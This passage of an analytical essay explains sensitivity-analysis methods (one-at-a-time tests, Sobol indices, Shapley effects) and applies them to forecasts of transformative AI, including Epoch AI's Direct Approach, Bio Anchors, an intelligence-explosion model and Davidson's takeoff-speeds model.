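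This works for the sum itself, because each input has the same effect whatever the value of the other. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains that the test is adequate only for such linear models, and finds that just 8% of the cases it reviewed were definitely linear. The chance of exceeding a threshold isn't linear even when the forecast is a sum. Neither change above takes *S* past 1.4, so the test suggests that *S* can't exceed 1.4, although the chance that it does is 8.3% when the inputs are independent.

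The problem grows with the number of inputs, because the test changes only one input at a time. With ten inputs, the tested points form a cross inside a ten-dimensional cube of possible values. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) calculates that even a sphere enclosing that cross fills only 0.25% of the cube.

Sobol indices cover the whole range of inputs. The index of an input is the share of the result's variance that an analyst would expect to remove by learning that input exactly:

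Sobol index = 1 − (average variance that remains once the input is known) / (total variance)

For *S*, the index is 31% for *X* and 69% for *Y*, which are their shares of the total variance. For the event that *S* exceeds 1.4, scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the indices are 15% and 27%. The other 58% comes from the interaction between *X* and *Y*. The analyst can remove it only by learning both inputs, because a high value of one is not enough to put *S* above 1.4.

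The usual reading of these indices assumes independent inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that with dependent inputs, an index is no longer the percentage of variance that an input explains. Suppose *X* and *Y* are normal with their usual standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5. Learning *X* removes 64% of the variance of *S* and learning *Y* removes 84%. These add up to almost 150% because each input also carries information about the other.

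Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, studies an alternative that divides the shared part among the inputs. With two inputs, the Shapley effect of each is the average of the share of variance it removes when learned first and the share it removes when learned second. That gives 40% for *X* and 60% for *Y*, which total 100%. An analyst who can measure only one input should still compare the shares removed when each is learned first, 64% for *X* and 84% for *Y*.

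### The Direct Approach model and the tournament forecasters

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For each year, the model multiplies spending on the largest training run by computation per dollar and by algorithmic progress to get effective compute. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute exceeds an uncertain requirement. The simulation draws spending growth and algorithmic progress separately, with no correlation between them.

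Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then ran the model with answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who have strong records of accuracy, and 89 experts.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
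| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median arrival year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of arrival by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

The ranges aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI's defaults are 80% intervals, while the tournament's ranges run from the median of the participants' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles. Taking medians this way, like averaging percentiles, leaves out much of the disagreement between participants, so the tournament's ranges are probably too narrow to represent the whole group.

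Hadshar also changed the inputs one at a time and found that spending growth contributed most to the difference in output, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The inputs themselves differed more on algorithms, where the superforecasters' midpoint was 0.29 OOM a year below Epoch AI's, than on spending, where it was 0.17 below. Algorithmic progress probably had less effect on the output because the model multiplies it by a factor with a median of about 0.66, to allow for the possibility that progress doesn't carry over fully from image recognition, and limits the total gain from algorithms to a median of about 5 OOM.

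The superforecasters gave lower estimates than Epoch AI for both growth rates, and an analyst who merges the two views can easily lose this correlation. Suppose the analyst weights the views equally and uses only the midpoints for spending and algorithms. If the analyst keeps each view intact, growth is either 0.63 or 0.18 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the analyst merges each input first and then draws the two independently, the standard deviation falls to 0.17, because half of the draws pair one group's spending estimate with the other group's algorithms estimate.

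The model gave a much higher forecast than the superforecasters did, even when it used their inputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with the model's 53%. The experts' median was 16%, compared with 65% from the model. Using the superforecasters' inputs lowered the model's forecast by 23 percentage points but left it 49 points above their own. The survey's stricter definition of transformative AI, which required economic growth of more than 15% in a year, may explain part of the gap. The rest presumably reflects doubts about the compute requirement, or about whether enough compute would transform the economy.

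The model is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI raised its ranges for spending and algorithms in October 2023, and the last published version has a median of 2029, though other changes contributed to that shift. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress also lies below every central estimate in the previous section's table, but the tournament asked specifically about image classification. Their spending range is an average up to 2050, so a few years of faster growth can't prove it wrong.

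### One wrong input in Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called Bio Anchors, used the same basic approach. It estimated how much compute transformative AI would need, using comparisons such as the human brain's computation, then projected when developers could afford that much. Its median date was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses a review by John Crox to compare the report's inputs with later data.

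Cotra was close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, whereas the later figure is 200%, or 3.0×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× Cotra expected. Dividing out algorithmic progress leaves compute growth of about 2.8× a year in the original forecast and 3.6× in the later data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall.

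A simple calculation shows what correcting each input would have done. Suppose AI had been 12 OOM short of the requirement, the rough distance that Astral Codex Ten mentions, and that growth stays constant:

| Inputs corrected | Growth of effective compute | Years to gain 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× a year | 21.6 |
| Compute only | 4.7× a year | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3× a year | 13.1 |
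| Both | 10.7× a year | 11.7 |

Correcting the error in algorithms alone shortens the wait by 8.5 years, and correcting the error in compute as well brings the reduction to 9.9 years. The reductions from correcting each error separately add up to more than 9.9 years, because a correction shortens the wait less when growth is already fast. Both errors were in the same direction, as they might be if they had a common cause, but the error in compute was small and added little to the large error in algorithms.

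Cotra's main source for algorithms was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell by 0.23 OOM a year. She halved this rate to about 0.11, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. The later figure is 0.48, so less than a third of the error came from her adjustment and the rest from the source. Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's low rate to its benchmark, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains. On harder tasks, algorithms can improve many times faster.

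Cotra acknowledged in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the model's other main components, and she gave readers tools for changing the inputs. But the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed it, argued that this made it overconfident. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would plausibly have identified these inputs as crucial if they had been distributions.

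That depends on how wide the distributions would have been, because Sobol indices can identify an important input only if its distribution already reflects how uncertain it is. Suppose compute growth has a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM a year and algorithmic progress is centred on 0.11. If algorithmic progress has a standard deviation of 0.03, its Sobol index is 8%, and the analysis would direct attention to other inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.15, its index is 69%. The later figure of 0.48 is about 12 standard deviations above the centre in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

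The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. Critics at the time had concentrated on the anchors, one of which estimated the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.

### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. Such a software intelligence explosion depends on both efficiency (research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do).

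Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency does, the tasks that still need humans hold back the rest. If only capability does, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. The model expresses the two conditions as ratios, each of which must exceed 1:

efficiency ratio = efficiency progress / growth of research inputs

capability ratio = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

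k measures how quickly long tasks become rare, s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, and σ measures how easily progress on one research task can replace progress on another. Growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means 2.5× a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Input | Baseline | Range | Sobol index for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
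| Growth of research inputs | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Task-length index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software share (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

In 200,000 independent draws of these inputs, the efficiency ratio exceeds 1 in 56% of cases, the capability ratio in 85%, and both in 49%. The baseline values give a capability ratio of 3.45, but the median in the simulation is 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

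Multiplying 56% by 85% gives 47.6%, slightly less than the simulated 49%. The two ratios are correlated even though the six inputs are independent, because growth of research inputs is in the denominator of both. A draw with slow growth therefore raises both ratios. The effect is small because other inputs cause most of the variation in each ratio.

Efficiency progress matters far more than the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs.

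### Are Tadepalli's inputs independent?

Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. This is a good argument for treating their measurement errors as independent. A miscount of OpenAI's staff, for example, doesn't affect a separate estimate of how fast the price of running AI models has fallen.

But efficiency progress and the growth of research inputs may themselves be related, because more research should produce faster progress. The model defines efficiency progress as the efficiency ratio multiplied by the growth of research inputs. This link wouldn't require the errors in the two estimates to be correlated if both covered the same period and each were accurate apart from its own measurement error. However, the staff figures cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the others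 go back to 2012. Comparing different periods can add an error to the ratio that independent draws from the two ranges don't represent.

Some of the sources are also related. The task-length index and the growth of the time horizon both come from METR's set of tasks, and the software share comes from an analysis of time-horizon growth. Correlating these three inputs would probably change little because their Sobol indices are so small.

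To test the more important pair, we can approximate efficiency progress and the growth of research inputs as lognormal variables whose natural logarithms have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.17. If they are independent, the efficiency ratio has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 2.5, which matches the simulation. A correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms narrows the interval to about 0.59 to 1.95. The chance that the ratio exceeds 1 rises only from 56% to 59%, because the median is 1.07 and the spread has little effect on the chance of exceeding a value so close to the median.

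The chance of an explosion changes even less. The correlation makes the efficiency ratio slightly higher when research inputs grow quickly, which is also when the capability ratio is lower. The correlation between the two ratios therefore goes from slightly positive to slightly negative. This offsets the higher chance that the efficiency ratio exceeds 1, so the chance that both ratios exceed 1 stays at about 49%.

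The correlation also doesn't change the ranking of the two inputs. With or without it, knowing the value of efficiency progress would remove about 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the efficiency ratio, because efficiency progress is much more uncertain than the growth of research inputs.

A different choice affects the tails more. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, from 0.09 to 1.17, giving the highest a weight of one-half and the others one-sixth each. The standard deviation of 0.40 is the weighted average of the four sources' own standard deviations. It therefore leaves out the disagreement between them, although the highest estimate is thirteen times the lowest. Averaging the four densities instead, as in a linear pool, gives a standard deviation of about 1.0:

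| Efficiency ratio | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.7 | Linear pool of the four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 4% | 0.6% | 19% |
| Above 1 | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Above 2 | 8% | 2% | 13% |

Almost all of the 19% comes from the lowest estimate, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale. An analyst may have good reasons to discard that estimate, but it is hard to justify giving it a weight of one-sixth and then leaving out how far it is from the others. The chance of exceeding 1 is similar in all three columns, so the headline result is much more robust than the rest of the distribution.

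Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could stop an explosion, and counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain. Changing the six distributions cannot correct either limitation.

### Linked parameters in a model of takeoff

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. The best guess is that the second milestone requires 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first. This difference is called the effective FLOP gap, and economic equations describe how investment and AI-assisted research close it. Across 10,000 simulation runs, the median time between the milestones is 2.9 years, and *Monte Carlo analysis*,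 a results page on the model's website, gives a median date of 2043 for full automation.

The simulation limits the gap to the distance between existing AI systems and the requirement for full automation, so a draw in which full automation is easy can't also have a large gap. According to Davidson, this lowers the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 OOM and the median takeoff from about 5 years to 4. The remaining reduction comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Unlike the correlation in the previous example, this constraint moves the middle of the forecast, because it rules out large gaps but not small ones.

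The model also links the difficulty of full automation to the timing of early milestones, which users could easily miss. When a critic made full automation 1,000 times harder than in the best guess but kept 20% automation exactly as hard as before, AI in the model reached 6% automation about two and a half years earlier, though the change should have no obvious effect on milestones below 20%. The 6% milestone matters because the model assumes that investors then recognise AI's potential and start spending much more.

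The cause is a formula that calculates every milestone from two parameters, the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. Let T be the requirement and G the gap, both in powers of ten. The requirement for 20% automation is T − G, but the one for 5% is T − (9.5/7) × G. Raising T and G by 3 keeps the first the same and lowers the second by about 1.1:

| Share of tasks AI can automate | Operations needed, best guess | Operations needed, full automation 1,000 times harder |
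|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The critic rewrote the formula so that the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks are fixed fractions of the requirement for automating 20%. Making full automation harder then left the early milestones unchanged, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. But if the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it may well be too, and the new formula can't represent that.

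The same problem affects one of the model's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed. This follows directly in the model because, with that difficulty fixed, a larger gap in difficulty between 20% and full automation makes 20% automation easier, so AI starts to attract investment and help with research sooner.

In reality, whatever slows takeoff may also change other parameters. For example, practical bottlenecks that make some tasks hard to automate could widen the gap and also make it harder for plentiful AI labour to compensate for scarce human labour. When the critic changed the corresponding parameters together and removed the model's option of trading training compute for more runtime compute, a slower takeoff came with later full automation.

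The critic's settings don't prove that this is the likely outcome, but they show that the relationship depends on what causes a slow takeoff, which changing one parameter can't reveal. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the website's own analysis of which parameters matter "superficial", so that analysis isn't a reliable guide to combinations of settings.

The formula matters less for the overall distribution of dates. In the simulation, the 10th and 90th percentiles for the year in which investors react are 2026.6 and 2083.1, so a shift of two and a half years is relatively small. It is large, though, for someone who wants to know what a particular discovery about the difficulty of automation implies.

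A later update of the model also held one parameter fixed while changing another. An analyst estimated that AI systems from 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then added the model's assumed distance between that level and full automation to get a new requirement for full automation, almost 4 orders of magnitude lower than the original. This change alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2032. Someone who thinks that current systems are closer to 2.5% than to zero, but that the remaining tasks are much harder than the model assumes, would need to increase the assumed distance as well.

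### When each kind of error matters most

Correlation has a limited effect when a forecast multiplies or divides two inputs and one is much more uncertain than the other. On a log scale, a perfect negative correlation would widen the spread of Tadepalli's efficiency ratio by only 31% compared with independence, while including the disagreement between sources multiplies the spread by about 2.4. Correlation matters more when a forecast adds many inputs with similar spreads, as AI 2027 does with its six gaps, and when the question is about a tail rather than a threshold near the median.

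When an input compounds over many years, a range that is too narrow or in the wrong place is a greater danger than correlation. In Bio Anchors, no correlation between the other inputs could have compensated for a rate of algorithmic progress that was too low by a factor of four on a log scale. Correlation would have mattered more if several inputs had been wrong by similar amounts. The tournament is closer to that case, because the superforecasters' low rates for spending and algorithms each delayed the forecast considerably.

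The model's structure matters most when people disagree about what the result means or ask what changing one input would do. Using the superforecasters' inputs in the Direct Approach left more than two-thirds of the gap between its default forecast for 2070 and their own. In the takeoff model, the same change in difficulty brings early investment forward under one formula and leaves it unchanged under another. Adding a correlation coefficient to either simulation would not resolve these disagreements, because they concern which quantities determine the result and which stay fixed when another changes.
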